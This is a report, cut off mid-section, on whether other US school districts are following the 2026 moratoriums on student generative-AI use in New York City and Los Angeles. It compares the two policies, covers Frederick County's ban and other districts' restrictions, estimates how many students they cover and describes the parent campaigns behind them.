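# Whether other US school districts follow New York City and Los Angeles in restricting student AI use

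## What did New York City and Los Angeles restrict in September 2026?

On 2 September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI, software such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini that produces text, images or other content from a user's instructions. New York City Public Schools banned it through eighth grade, the year most students turn 14, and allowed high-school students a small amount of supervised use. The Los Angeles Unified School District blocked it for every grade on the laptops and tablets it issues. Both restrictions are moratoriums, meaning they have a stated end or review date, and cover the 2026–27 school year while each district works out a longer-term policy.

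Klein (2026), covering the announcements for the trade newspaper Education Week, asked in the headline, "Will Other Districts Follow?" The two districts' size and record are reasons to ask. Klein describes New York as a bellwether for how districts react to AI. It blocked ChatGPT soon after the program's release in late 2022, changed course within months, and then set up an office for AI policy when many districts were looking for ways to teach with the technology. In June 2026, the Los Angeles board approved limits on screen time by grade, among the first in any large district. K-12 Dive, another education trade publication, reported that some education-technology experts were already worried about ripple effects elsewhere.

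### Who decides in American schools

A school district runs the public schools in its area, usually under an elected board, and makes most decisions about classroom technology. The California Department of Education's *Largest & Smallest Public School Districts* (2026) ranks 1,011 districts in that state, including a few county offices, from Los Angeles down to one with two students. Los Angeles has an elected board of seven members. In New York City, the mayor controls the public schools, so parents who wanted a two-year moratorium took their petition to City Hall, as Bamberger reported in *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*.

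States can set rules for all their districts. New York State bans phones in schools, and a 2026 Utah law stops schools from using AI to grade students' work. States can also issue guidance, as California did in July 2026 when it published a model AI policy for its districts (California Department of Education, *Release of Model Policy*, 2026). No state law required either of the September moratoriums. In an August letter to schools, the US Department of Education warned against confusing classroom technology with consumer technology, but it also called limits on devices a local decision, according to K-12 Dive. Each further restriction would therefore need its own decision by a board, a superintendent or a mayor, unless a state legislature acted.

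### New York City

New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani and schools chancellor Kamar Samuels jointly announced a one-year moratorium on students' use of generative AI in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). It runs from 2-K, the city's classes for two-year-olds, through eighth grade and covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the school system's enrolment.

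The moratorium covers all software with student-facing generative AI, including reading and mathematics programs that schools bought for other purposes. The city said it would switch off the AI in these products or drop them. New York City Public Schools' policy page, *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, defines artificial intelligence broadly, as systems that find patterns, make predictions or create content, but applies the student restrictions only to generative AI. A program that only predicts which quiz question a child should see next would presumably still be allowed.

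Companion chatbots, which Klein describes as offering students mental health or emotional support, are banned in every grade.

High-school students may encounter generative AI in lessons about it, in career and technical courses, and in pilots. The lessons, which everyone must take, are two 45-minute modules a year on how AI works, bias and data privacy, and appropriate use in school. Students in career and technical courses also take a longer literacy course and may use AI tools under a teacher's supervision where the work calls for them. The policy doesn't limit how many students may use AI in these courses.

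The pilots have tighter terms. At most 50,000 students in general education classes may take part, in no more than five classes per high school, each student in one pilot only. Any high school may apply. A trained teacher must supervise directly, and the city chose the five products itself:

- Quill, for English classes, gives practice in close reading and in backing claims with evidence, for up to 15 minutes a week.
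- Edia coaches students through mathematics step by step, for up to 20 minutes a week, in class and never as homework.
- Brisk Teaching provides guided practice on texts or videos that the teacher selects, once or twice a week.
- Playlab lets students work with applications built for a particular assignment and examine the output for bias, for no more than two assignments per marking period.
- Intel AI-Ready Schools takes one period a week for a semester-long project on a problem in the students' community.

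Mamdani told reporters that none of the five is a chatbot and that no student would spend more than 45 minutes a week on them, according to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026). The policy page is slightly looser, listing the weekly minutes as "examples of expected dosage". The cap on how many students can take part matters more. If 600,000 children are two-thirds of enrolment, roughly 300,000 students are in the upper grades, and the pilots can reach about one in six of them. High-school students outside the pilots and the career courses will have no official contact with generative AI during the year beyond 90 minutes of lessons about it.

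The moratorium has exceptions for students with disabilities and students who are learning English. An Individualized Education Program (IEP) is a legal plan that sets out the support a student with a disability must receive, and a 504 plan is a similar document for students outside special education. The moratorium does not apply to assistive technology in either kind of plan, which the district says it must provide whatever its AI policy. Ailish Brady, the mayor's senior adviser for education, gave the example of students with severe cerebral palsy who write whole papers with eye-tracking software. For English learners, she mentioned an approved app that translates between teachers, students and parents. Harder cases, such as a general-purpose AI tool that a teacher thinks would help one student, go to the staff who manage that student's plan.

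New York announced screen-time rules on the same day. The district prohibits one-to-one time on a computer or tablet in class for children through second grade. For older children it only recommends a daily maximum, which is half an hour from third to fifth grade and 45 minutes in middle school. Assistive technology, tests, remote-learning days and centrally approved work such as coding or e-books do not count. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, told Klein that the figures for older children were "easily ignored recommendations".

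Teachers may still use approved AI tools to plan lessons and handle administrative work, but not to grade, monitor behaviour or decide on a student's placement, promotion or graduation. Samuels said that this guidance had been in place since March. The March guidance also covered student use, and Chalkbeat's *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools* described that part at the time as a rough road map for whether and when to bring AI tools into class. It sorted uses by the colours of a traffic light. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that nearly all student use was rated yellow, which left the choice to individual teachers. After a backlash, the district paused the draft, and Samuels conceded that it had "missed the mark". The September moratorium was New York's second attempt at a rule for students within six months, and it was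 much stricter than the first.

It is unclear how strictly schools will apply the policy. When reporters asked whether students who used AI would be punished and whether teachers would be held accountable, Mamdani said the city trusted its principals, superintendents and teachers to carry out the policy, and named no penalty. Samuels responded to a question about students who cheat with AI at home by offering continued support for teachers and conversations with parents. The city has the firmest control over purchasing, where schools can use only software that has passed a central review. The review checks privacy and security but does not yet test whether a product helps anyone learn.

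Mamdani said the moratorium lasts one year, not the two that campaigners had sought, because the city wanted to judge the results and then extend or amend the policy. A new Technology in Schools Coalition of students, educators, parents, elected officials, union representatives and outside experts will advise the city, with a report due in April 2027. Its members are unlikely to agree on everything, since those who said they would serve include Robert Carroll, a state legislator who has introduced a bill with a similar restriction, and Julie Samuels, who heads the technology-industry group Tech:NYC and wants more AI career training for high-school students. They will have little evidence to work with, because classes began on 10 September, about seven months before the report is due, and the district describes its own plan for evaluating the pilots as "limited".

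### Los Angeles

The Los Angeles moratorium came to light at the first meeting of a school board committee on generative AI, where the district's chief academic officer and its head of technology told board members that students could no longer use generative AI tools on district devices. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that senior administrators had acted on their own authority, in the spirit of the board's unanimous June vote on screen time. That vote had created the committee to recommend limits on AI but had not set any itself.

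Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, had thought the previous year's policy still applied. Another board member, Nick Melvoin, wanted the district to publicise the change but voiced "some discomfort" that the board had not authorised it. Neither objected to the change itself. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium rewrote their speeches on the spot and thanked the district instead.

The district's policy before the moratorium was already fairly restrictive. Students could use approved AI tools from the age of 13, once they had completed a lesson on "digital citizenship" and reviewed the district's rules on responsible use. The moratorium withdrew that permission. The new block also covers younger children, who never had permission.

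The district enforces the block with a web filter, software that stops chosen sites or page features from loading. Dale, in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, identifies the filter as Lightspeed, which prevents students from opening any site or app in its category of AI tools on a district Chromebook. Tablets have a comparable tool. The filter also works on a student's own computer when the student signs in with a district profile. The district does not block AI outside that profile, and it had no policy on students' use of AI on personal devices. Teachers may still use AI on their district devices.

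Reports differ on how many students the moratorium covers because they use different enrollment counts. ABC7's *LAUSD reports drop in enrollment amid immigration raids* cites a figure of more than 429,000 from the district's website. The California Department of Education's official count for 2025–26 is 497,105. The district reported 392,654 for the same year, down from 409,108 a year earlier, according to LAist's *LA Unified loses students across the district as immigration sweeps intensify*. The difference of about 104,000 is probably students in charter schools, which are publicly funded but largely run themselves, so the state's count likely overstates how many students the district's filter covers. A better estimate is 378,000, the district's projected enrollment from transitional kindergarten to twelfth grade in 2026–27, according to LAist's *LAUSD students head back to school*.

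Los Angeles's end date is less definite than New York's. According to Blume, board members heard that the tools would be unavailable "until further notice", but a district spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restriction covers the 2026–27 school year while the district reviews classroom use and safeguards. Gonez said she did not expect "a pause for forever". The committee, which includes three of the board's seven members, is to make recommendations by the end of that school year, and the full board could then vote on them. The committee's calendar includes a meeting on 9 December 2026 and runs to 7 April 2027.

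The restrictions were still in force five weeks later. EdSource's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026), published on 9 October, found education experts and students divided over them. Los Angeles has since also blocked AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results.

### The two policies compared

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | Moratorium from 2-K to grade 8; limited use in grades 9–12 | Moratorium in all grades |
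| Students | Nearly 600,000 under the moratorium | About 378,000 (projection) |
| Where it applies | Software in school, including AI built into other products | School-issued devices and district accounts |
| Duration | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year, pending review |
| Exceptions | Assistive technology, tools for English learners, career courses, five high-school pilots | None in the September reports |
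| Teachers | May plan lessons with AI; may not grade with it | May use AI on district devices |
| Type of decision | Policy of the mayor and chancellor | Administrative order, without a board vote |
| Review | Coalition report in April 2027 | Committee recommendations by the end of the school year |

Los Angeles probably allows some exceptions, even though its entry under exceptions is blank. Federal disability law applies there as it does in New York, so technology that a student's plan requires should remain available.

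News From The States called New York's approach "similar but less broad", which is true of the grades it covers, but New York's moratorium applies to over 200,000 more children. The two policies also affect different ages most. Los Angeles took AI away from teenagers, the only students who had been allowed to use it. New York mainly restricted younger children, some of whom had been learning to read by talking to AI programs, and still allowed teenagers limited use. A district that wanted to follow their example would have to choose between two fairly different ideas about who needs protecting.

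Smaller districts can also copy Los Angeles's approach much more easily than New York's. The Los Angeles order needed a decision by senior staff and a setting in a filter the district already had. New York had to catalogue the AI in its classrooms, judge dozens of products, pick five for the pilots and write rules for the exceptions.

### The ChatGPT bans of 2022–23

Both districts had blocked ChatGPT before. Los Angeles did so in December 2022, within weeks of the chatbot's release, and New York blocked it on district devices and networks in January 2023. Mills Rodrigo names Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland, California, among the districts that soon did the same.

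New York City said it was worried about cheating. It put ChatGPT on a list of restricted websites alongside Netflix, Roblox and YouTube, according to *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools* (Klein, 2023). By 18 May 2023, David Banks, then the schools chancellor, had renounced this approach in an essay for Chalkbeat, writing that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what generative AI could do for students and teachers, who would live and work with it anyway. Teachers at a Queens middle school had helped change minds at district headquarters by using ChatGPT to debate the ethics of AI with their classes and to check the accuracy of its answers. Banks promised support for schools that wanted to explore such tools, but it was unclear at the time whether the district would lift the block entirely. In August 2023, the Los Angeles superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said his district was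 also considering a more permissive policy.

The episode is decent evidence that restrictions can multiply quickly after the biggest districts act, but weaker evidence that the other districts were imitating them. Every district met the same new product in the same winter, with the same worry about homework, and many might have blocked it even if New York had not. The reversal is easier to interpret. It suggests that a hasty ban may not last until summer if the district's own teachers find uses for the tool.

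Jean-Claude Brizard, chief executive of the education nonprofit Digital Promise and a former New York principal, told Klein that the new policy felt like a "knee-jerk reaction". Banks had used almost the same words about the 2023 block, but the description fits New York's new policy less well. The 2023 block was a response to a single website that, by Banks's own account, had caught the district "off guard". The 2026 moratorium followed three years of experience with the technology, a failed draft and months of public consultation, and it came with a date for reconsidering it. The Los Angeles order looks more like its predecessor because staff imposed it without a public debate, but a board committee was already working on a replacement.

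The politics have also changed, because organised parents and teachers in both cities asked for these moratoriums. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition to any retreat, which would make a quiet reversal like the one in May 2023 much harder. Still, neither city has decided whether to keep its policy in 2027. Mamdani has left room to loosen or extend New York's, and Gonez has described the Los Angeles moratorium as time to think. A district that copies either policy this year could find that the city later drops it.

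## Which other districts have restricted student AI use?

Frederick County, Maryland, is the only clear case of a district adopting a restriction comparable to New York's or Los Angeles's between 2 September and early December 2026. Its school board voted 6–1 on 7 October to bar students in every grade from using AI, with some exceptions. Other districts probably did the same, since a small board can change a technology rule without press coverage. Several districts had restricted student AI use before the two cities did, mostly for younger children, and at least two more in Maryland were still debating restrictions in late autumn.

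### What would count as following

A district counts as following New York City or Los Angeles only if it imposes a restriction of comparable scope after 2 September 2026 and there is some sign that one of the two cities influenced the decision.

A district's restriction is comparable in scope if it bars generative AI in general, rather than one product, for at least the elementary and middle grades. This is roughly New York's policy, and Los Angeles also includes high schools. A district can make exceptions for students with disabilities or for lessons about AI, as New York does. It can also keep some embedded AI, which is generative AI built into a product that schools bought for another purpose. Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, said in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) that districts announcing a ban probably mean they are turning off chatbots and tools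 that write a student's essay or solve a maths problem. Requiring districts to remove all embedded AI would have excluded Los Angeles in early September, when students could still see Google's AI Overviews.

Whether New York or Los Angeles influenced another district is much harder to establish than the scope or timing of that district's restrictions. The best evidence would be a board member or a staff memo citing one of the cities as a reason. The order of events is weak evidence, as it was with the ChatGPT bans of 2022–23. *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026) described districts and states as already responding to "a tidal wave of anti-technology backlash" when New York made its announcement.

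### Frederick County, Maryland

The school board in Frederick County, Maryland, voted to ban AI use (Rajaee, 2026, *Frederick County School Board votes to ban AI use*, FOX 5 Washington). The district has roughly 48,000 students.

Over the summer, the district was moving towards more AI. Scott Murphy, its director of curriculum and instruction, said that it had not officially endorsed any AI tool but was considering Gemini, which it could offer through teachers' and students' existing Google accounts. According to Cecil TV's *Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies*, it also planned a local advisory group to monitor how schools applied its AI guidelines. By the start of the school year, the district had gone ahead with Gemini. TechSpot's *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI, banning it across all grades* (2026) reports that middle and high school students could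 use it with a teacher's permission, while other AI platforms stayed blocked on school devices. Murphy defended the choice by saying that no other tool the district evaluated had met the state's safety and privacy standards.

The board reacted badly to the rollout. One member was frustrated that parents had no warning about Gemini, even though people had already used AI to make inappropriate images of students and to bully others, and AI had given bad advice on mental health. Teachers could refuse permission to use Gemini but could not disable it on students' devices, which weakened the main safeguard.

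In September the board narrowed its options to a ban through fifth grade or a ban through eighth grade. Steven Blivess, the district's chief legal counsel, presented the leadership's recommendation to stop at fifth grade. That option would probably have changed very little, because the district had opened Gemini only to older students and already blocked the other platforms. A ban through eighth grade would have withdrawn Gemini from middle schools.

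The push to include high schools came largely from people who had taught or studied in them. The fullest account of the October meeting is an approving editorial reprinted by a Pennsylvania newspaper, in the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *What other newspapers are saying* (2026). Most board members seemed to favour stopping the ban at eighth grade, and one of them, Chad King Wilson Sr., moved to do so before public comments. Four teachers from Urbana High School then asked for a ban in all grades, as did Alex Thomas, a graduate of another local high school and a former student member of the board. The tone of the meeting changed when the current student member, Thora Mintz, said she would also prefer a full ban. Jaime Brennan said she had always favoured one, Colt Black wanted one too, and the board's president, Dean Rose, said he would support nothing less. Wilson withdrew his motion and proposed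 a full ban, which passed.

Supporters mainly argued that AI could damage learning and was arriving too fast. Board member Janie Inglis Monier made both points, saying that AI could shortcut learning. Justin Heid, who leads the local teachers' association, said several teachers had gone back to paper and pencil because they worried students would have AI do their work. Many parents agreed that children could come to rely too heavily on AI. The worry about fake images and bullying is a weaker argument for this rule, since a district has little control over what students do with their own phones at home.

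Rae Gallagher cast the only vote against. She said that the district already had guardrails around Gemini, that AI could be a useful study aid, and that a ban in high school might leave students less prepared for college. Some parents shared her concern about college. The complaint that teachers couldn't switch Gemini off weakened her point about guardrails, but it was as much a reason to fix the controls as to remove the tool.

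The policy allows students to use AI when AI literacy lessons require it, when a course or extracurricular activity requires it, or when the superintendent or a designee approves it. TechSpot also mentions accommodations for students with disabilities. Superintendent approval could become the widest exception, and the administration that would grant it had recommended a much narrower ban. As written, Frederick's rule is stricter than New York's for high school students, but its strictness in practice will depend on how often the superintendent approves AI use.

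The editorial calls the ban the right choice "at least for now", but neither it nor TechSpot gives an end date. Without one, Frederick's rule is a restriction rather than a moratorium like those New York and Los Angeles adopted.

#### Did the two cities influence the vote?

Frederick clearly meets the criteria for scope and timing, but there is little evidence that New York or Los Angeles influenced it. None of the arguments that the editorial and TechSpot attribute to board members mentions either city, and the comparison in TechSpot's article is the reporter's own. Board members could easily have known about the two cities' restrictions. Conduit Street's *Two Largest School Districts In the US Banned AI In Classrooms*, a short item on the blog of Maryland's association of counties, had passed the news on to local officials in September.

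The eighth-grade option has the same cut-off as New York's policy, which may reflect New York's influence. But eighth grade is also where middle school ends, and in July, before New York had its policy, the chair of the school board in Fairfax County, Virginia, said she could accept a ban up to the same grade.

Maryland law better explains why Frederick took up the question when it did. In May, Governor Wes Moore signed the Artificial Intelligence Ready Schools Act, which required the state education department to issue recommendations and then gave districts 120 days to set their own policies, according to the University of Maryland's *Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies*. Every board in the state therefore had a reason to discuss AI that autumn. But the law doesn't explain why Frederick chose a ban. The state's guidelines were meant to help teachers use the technology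 as well as keep students safe, and Murphy had said over the summer that the district's existing policy already complied with them.

The board seems to have turned against student AI mostly for local reasons: the way Gemini was introduced, teachers' inability to switch it off, and a student member who wanted it removed. The restrictions in New York City and Los Angeles may have made a full ban seem less unusual, but any claim that they had more influence than that would need a statement from a board member.

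### Boards still deciding

Two other Maryland districts had not adopted bans when local reporters last wrote about them, though they were under the same state law and had heard the same news from New York and Los Angeles.

In October, the Anne Arundel County school board considered a draft policy that tells the district to set rules and limits for student AI use without specifying them. It could lead to a ban or to a list of approved tools. Calefati (2026), in *Anne Arundel parents, teachers urge school board to restrict AI*, reported on 23 October that parents and teachers had pressed for tighter limits. One parent asked, "Why are we rushing to embrace AI blindly?" By 17 November the superintendent, Mark Bedell, was holding community meetings, having pledged to listen to families before making a recommendation. Calefati (2026), in *Ban it or embrace it?*, found the parents divided.

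At the start of December, members of a group called Schools Beyond Screens were hoping to change the Baltimore City district's technology policy, according to Lora (2026), in *Baltimore parents, teachers join national push to ban AI in schools*. K-12 Dive's *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (2026) describes Schools Beyond Screens as the parent and teacher group that had campaigned for the Los Angeles screen-time limits, and the group celebrated the AI moratorium there. The link to Los Angeles is therefore easier to see than in Frederick, and if Baltimore adopted a broad restriction after this campaign, the case for influence would be much stronger than Frederick's. Baltimore had no new rule as of 1 December. Chicago also had a campaign but no new rule in September, when about half the candidates for the school board had signed a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium.

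Individual teachers can restrict AI use without waiting for a school board. Lora's article features Lee Krempel, a twelfth-grade English teacher at a Baltimore high school who requires pen and paper for many assignments and explains to students what research has found about relying too heavily on AI. Such rules could be common, but counts of district policies don't include them.

In *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle With Classroom AI Policy* (Hendrix, Mills Rodrigo and Karpas, 2026), Mills Rodrigo described a survey of roughly the 25 largest districts, most of which had started the school year with cautious guidance and few firm rules on when students could use AI. He expected many of them to watch New York and Los Angeles before acting. He reasoned that districts remember the short-lived ChatGPT bans and do not want to retreat and apologise again. If he is right, the two cities' example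 could delay other restrictions this school year and encourage them in the next, once New York and Los Angeles have published their reviews.

### Districts that acted before September

Restrictions on student AI use were spreading before New York and Los Angeles announced theirs. Whiteboard Advisors' *What We're Reading* (2026), a newsletter from an education consultancy, listed four districts that moved to limit classroom AI in one week of June. It included New York because the city delayed its guidance after a rally at City Hall. The others were Portland, Oregon; San Diego; and Cleveland, which passed a general AI policy ahead of a state deadline.

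Fairfax County, in the Virginia suburbs of Washington, came closest to what the two cities later did. Its board voted on 16 July to bar elementary school students from using generative AI, with narrow exceptions, until it adopts a formal policy. The debate had started the previous autumn, when the district announced it would join a pilot of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teachers. Mateo Dunne, who introduced the motion, wanted to bar older students as well. He argued that AI features were already running on school-issued devices without a full accounting or a board policy.

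Other members balked at a ban in all grades, mainly because they were unsure what it would cover. The chair, Robyn Lady, asked how anyone would turn off the spelling and grammar checks in Word. Some wanted to protect student projects such as an award-winning app that secondary students had built to analyse bias and misinformation in news stories. Melanie Meren disagreed, saying AI in design programs such as Canva belonged in the same category as a chatbot because both let students take the easy way out. FFXnow's *Fairfax County School Board approves restrictions on generative AI, digital devices* (2026) reports that the board settled on guardrails for secondary students and gave the superintendent until 14 January 2027 to list the generative AI tools on school devices. That list could reopen the argument over older students.

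Portland's school board voted unanimously on 23 June to attach a temporary pause on generative AI to the district's budget. The pause limits the district's expansion of the technology more than students' use of it. Until the board adopts a policy, it must approve every contract involving generative AI in advance, including those below the usual $150,000 threshold. Staff had 120 days, or until about 21 October, to report on the tools in use, their costs and the data that vendors receive. Virginia La Forte, who led the effort, said that students must never be "treated as a commodity". Some of her colleagues objected to making policy through a budget amendment, and the vice chair, Michelle DePass, warned that rushed decisions shut people out, according to Willamette Week's *School Board Pauses Generative Artificial Intelligence in PPS* (2026).

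San Diego chose a narrower rule that, from August, let students use AI only through apps the district had approved. Los Angeles abandoned a similar policy a few weeks later.

Hendrix and colleagues name two districts that had barred younger children from using AI before the school year began. The Katy Independent School District, near Houston, restricted generative AI in kindergarten through sixth grade, and Haddonfield, New Jersey, barred AI in kindergarten through second grade.

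Sequeira (2026), in *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use*, wrote for the news service Stateline that smaller districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington had taken "similar steps", but did not name them. This list has circulated widely since September. Katy may be one of the Texas districts, and Seattle, which Mills Rodrigo lists among the districts that blocked ChatGPT in early 2023, might be one of those in Washington. The districts in Colorado, Kansas and Minnesota remain unidentified. "Similar" may be too strong, since Sequeira adds that these districts blocked or limited tools such as ChatGPT and that some allow approved platforms under a teacher's supervision. Conduit Street called these limits "other bans" when it summarised the article for Maryland's counties.

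The table lists the restrictions in districts that can be named. Enrolments are approximate and include all grades, even those the restrictions don't cover.

| District | Decision | Enrolment | Grades | What it restricts | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frederick County, Maryland | Board vote, 6–1, 7 October 2026 | 48,000 | Pre-K–12 | Student use of AI, with exceptions for AI literacy, course requirements and superintendent's approval | Harm to learning; speed of change; Gemini rollout without notice to parents |
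| Fairfax County, Virginia | Board vote, 16 July 2026 | 180,000 | Elementary | Student use of generative AI, with narrow exceptions | AI already on school devices without a board policy |
| Portland, Oregon | Unanimous board vote, 23 June 2026 | 43,000 | All | Expansion of generative AI; new contracts need board approval | Student data; time to write a policy |
| San Diego, California | District policy, June 2026, in force from August | 95,000 | All | AI outside district-approved apps | Unclear |
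| Katy, Texas | District restriction, before September 2026 | 95,000 | K–6 | Student use of generative AI | Unclear |
| Haddonfield, New Jersey | District restriction, before September 2026 | Under 3,000 | K–2 | Student use of AI | Unclear |

Only Frederick meets the criteria for both scope and timing. The five earlier districts acted before the announcement, and none of their rules goes as far as New York's. Their rules suggest that New York and Los Angeles joined a movement as much as they started one. In Frederick and Fairfax, the backlash came after the district itself had introduced AI, through a Gemini rollout in one and a partnership with OpenAI in the other. Portland's campaigners were also reacting to what their district had done with AI during the previous school year. Districts that have made similar deals may be more likely to face a fight over a ban than districts where people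 have only New York's example to react to.

### How many students do comparable restrictions cover?

The United States has about 49.5 million public-school students and about 13,000 regular school districts, according to recent federal counts. The moratoriums in New York and Los Angeles cover nearly 600,000 and about 378,000 students, respectively, and Frederick's restriction covers about 48,000, for a total of about 1,026,000.

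| | Students covered | Share of students | Districts | Share of districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Los Angeles and Frederick | 1,026,000 | 2.1% | 3 | 0.02% |
| Frederick alone | 48,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.008% |

Comparable restrictions therefore cover about 2% of public-school students, and 95% of those students live in New York City or Los Angeles, which acted first. A looser definition of scope would also count the restricted grades in Fairfax and Katy. Those grades include roughly half of the two districts' students, about 140,000 children, and adding them would raise the national share only to 2.4%.

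These shares are minimums, because any comparable restriction missing from the list would raise them. The list probably understates the share of students slightly and the share of districts by a lot. Newspapers are very unlikely to miss a ban in a big city, so the missing districts are probably small, and the average American district has only about 3,800 students. Adding 50 districts of that size would raise the share of students from 2.1% to about 2.5%, but it would increase the number of districts from 3 to 53. The true share of students would be 5% only if the list were missing about 30 districts as large as Frederick.

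The figures also overstate how many students have lost access to AI at school. Many of the younger children in New York and Los Angeles may never have used it in class. In Frederick, only middle and high school students lost Gemini in the vote, because the district had not given younger students access.

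## How have parent groups spread the demand, and what has Chicago done?

More districts have faced campaigns for AI moratoriums than have adopted one. Parents in several cities now make much the same demand, sometimes through the same organisations. Chicago is the best test of whether these campaigns work, because before the November election campaigners there persuaded about half the school board candidates to commit to a three-year moratorium. By 4 December 2026 the district had not announced one.

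### From New York to a national campaign

New York parents were campaigning for a moratorium nine months before the city announced one. NYC Public School Parents (2025), a local blog, describes a forum on 6 December 2025 where State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, students, teachers and parents spoke about the risks of AI. The organisers then posted a petition asking Mayor-elect Mamdani for a two-year moratorium. In *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, Haimson based the demand on harm to privacy, thinking skills, creativity and the environment.

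The blog also linked to a toolkit from Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces (PACES). The toolkit included resolutions that parents could use as a starting point when asking the city's Community Education Councils, on which parents advise the school system, to back the moratorium.

Kelly Clancy, the parent who called New York's screen-time figures easy to ignore, founded PACES and sits on one of these councils. Clancy wrote on the blog of Fairplay, a national child-advocacy group, that parents had struggled to find information about AI in schools. PACES belongs to the Coalition for an AI Moratorium in NYC Schools, or AIM. Bamberger reported that AIM rallied at City Hall on 16 April 2026 and delivered a petition with more than 2,200 signatures. Fairplay called for a nationwide pause the same day, according to a statement published by Class Size Matters, a New York advocacy group. Fairplay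 wants the pause to last five years, and Clancy helped write its position.

In a PACES newsletter, Clancy argued that questions about what a given tool is for could wait: "for now, we have a moratorium to win." Leaving those questions open probably helps the demand spread, because parents who disagree about translation apps or reading tutors can still sign the same petition, and the same wording works in districts that have bought different software. But when a city agrees, its officials have to settle the exceptions that the campaign left open.

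New York's campaigners soon gained support on the City Council. According to K-12 Dive, 29 council members, more than half, wrote to Mamdani and Samuels asking for a two-year moratorium and called the district's draft guidance "flawed", partly because it did nothing to strengthen students' privacy in dealings with AI companies. In a June opinion article, council member Alexa Avilés and Clancy (2026) objected to the district paying tens of millions of dollars to technology companies while ignoring requests for a pause. Plans for an AI high school had already stalled in April after parents objected, as The Star's *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash* (2026) reported. The coalition also met Samuels in person to present its demand.

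The city settled on one year. David Monahan, Fairplay's campaign director, told Fortune (2026) that this was "a step in the right direction" but raised "serious concerns", and asked the city to extend it to two years. The campaign probably influenced New York's decision, given its access to the officials who made it and the backlash that had sunk the March guidance, but it had less influence over the terms.

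Some protests began over a product used in local schools. In Bend, Oregon, parents objected to Raina, a MagicSchool chatbot that the district had introduced early in 2026. *Bend parents protested an AI chatbot* (Baires, 2026) reports that their complaints dominated a school board meeting on 10 February. By then, MagicSchool had withdrawn Raina from students everywhere over concerns that children could form unhealthy relationships with it. The district's technology leader did not know this and was still defending the chatbot that week. A national campaign can offer arguments and a ready-made demand to parents like these, who are already angry.

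Schools Beyond Screens, the group that campaigned in Los Angeles, has spread more directly, with a branch in Chicago and members in Baltimore. The table lists the four groups most involved in the campaigns described here.

| Group | Where it is active | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces | New York City | A two-year moratorium on generative AI, as part of the AIM coalition |
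| Fairplay | Nationally, with support for the New York coalition | A five-year pause on AI in schools |
| Schools Beyond Screens | Los Angeles, Chicago and Baltimore | Limits on screen time and on AI |
| Illinois Families for Public Schools | Illinois, with its AI campaign in Chicago | A three-year moratorium on generative AI, screen-time limits and stronger privacy rules |

There are fewer organisers than the number of groups suggests. Clancy alone connects PACES, AIM, a Community Education Council and Fairplay's position statement, and the two Chicago groups share a candidate scorecard. The groups also disagree on how long a moratorium should last. The table includes lengths of two, three and five years, and the only city to negotiate the length with any of the groups chose one year.

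### Phones and laptops came first

Many of the arguments against student AI use come from earlier fights over phones and laptops. The sequence is clearest in Los Angeles, which adopted screen-time limits in June and the AI moratorium in September. Education Week (2026) quotes a campaigner who told the district's committee that her group had been seeking a moratorium in all grades and that "perhaps our work here is done."

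Some schools restricted phones and then laptops before AI became the main dispute. *Schools across America are quietly admitting that screens in classrooms made students worse off* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the example of McPherson Middle School in central Kansas, which banned phones and later cut back on laptops. Each restriction makes the next easier to argue for. A principal who has banned phones as a distraction can expect parents to ask about games and videos on school laptops, and a board that limits laptop time will have to say whether a chatbot is a good use of the time left.

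An earlier victory on phones also leaves campaigners with a mailing list and some sympathetic board members. But phone bans may not have led to AI restrictions, since a general distrust of classroom technology could have produced both. K-12 Dive describes the demand for AI moratoriums as growing alongside the push against devices. Phone bans are also a weaker precedent for enforcement, because a teacher can see a phone but may not notice generative AI when it is a new button in a program the class has used for years.

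### How many parents agree?

It is hard to tell how many parents want a moratorium. In June, Klein (2026) reported on a survey that asked educators what parents think. Among those in public school districts, 61% said most parents and caregivers feel there is too much technology in schools, while 37% said families feel the amount is "just right". These figures show that schools feel pressure from parents, but they are a poor measure of support for a moratorium. The question was about technology in general, and the educators were guessing at parents' views. Those who hear complaints may also overestimate how common they are.

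The petitions don't settle the question either. New York's 2,200 signatures came from a city with roughly 900,000 public-school students, and some signers were not parents. Parents in Anne Arundel and Frederick counties were divided, and other parents want something milder than a ban. Jennifer Toure, who has young children in a Chicago school, told a board committee in December that she was surprised to learn from her children that they were watching videos and doing online lessons in class. She asked for openness with families, protection for the youngest children and policies "realistic for the world our children are growing up in" (Kelleher, 2026, *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens*).

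Supporters of classroom technology have started to compete for these parents' support. In June, ISTE, an association for educators who use technology, joined the school-information site GreatSchools.org to launch its own pledge, meant to reassure families that someone has thought about why children are using a device. Schools that sign it promise "safe and purposeful" use of technology, which a district could do without removing any AI.

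### The Chicago pledge

In July 2026, Illinois Families for Public Schools, a parent group that had long lobbied on student privacy, started asking Chicago school board candidates to sign its pledge. All 21 seats on the board were up for election for the first time, ending 30 years of mayoral control. In *Should Chicago's school board ban AI for three years?* (Koumpilova, 2026), Cassie Creswell, who leads the group, said it wanted to use these races to get commitments from candidates.

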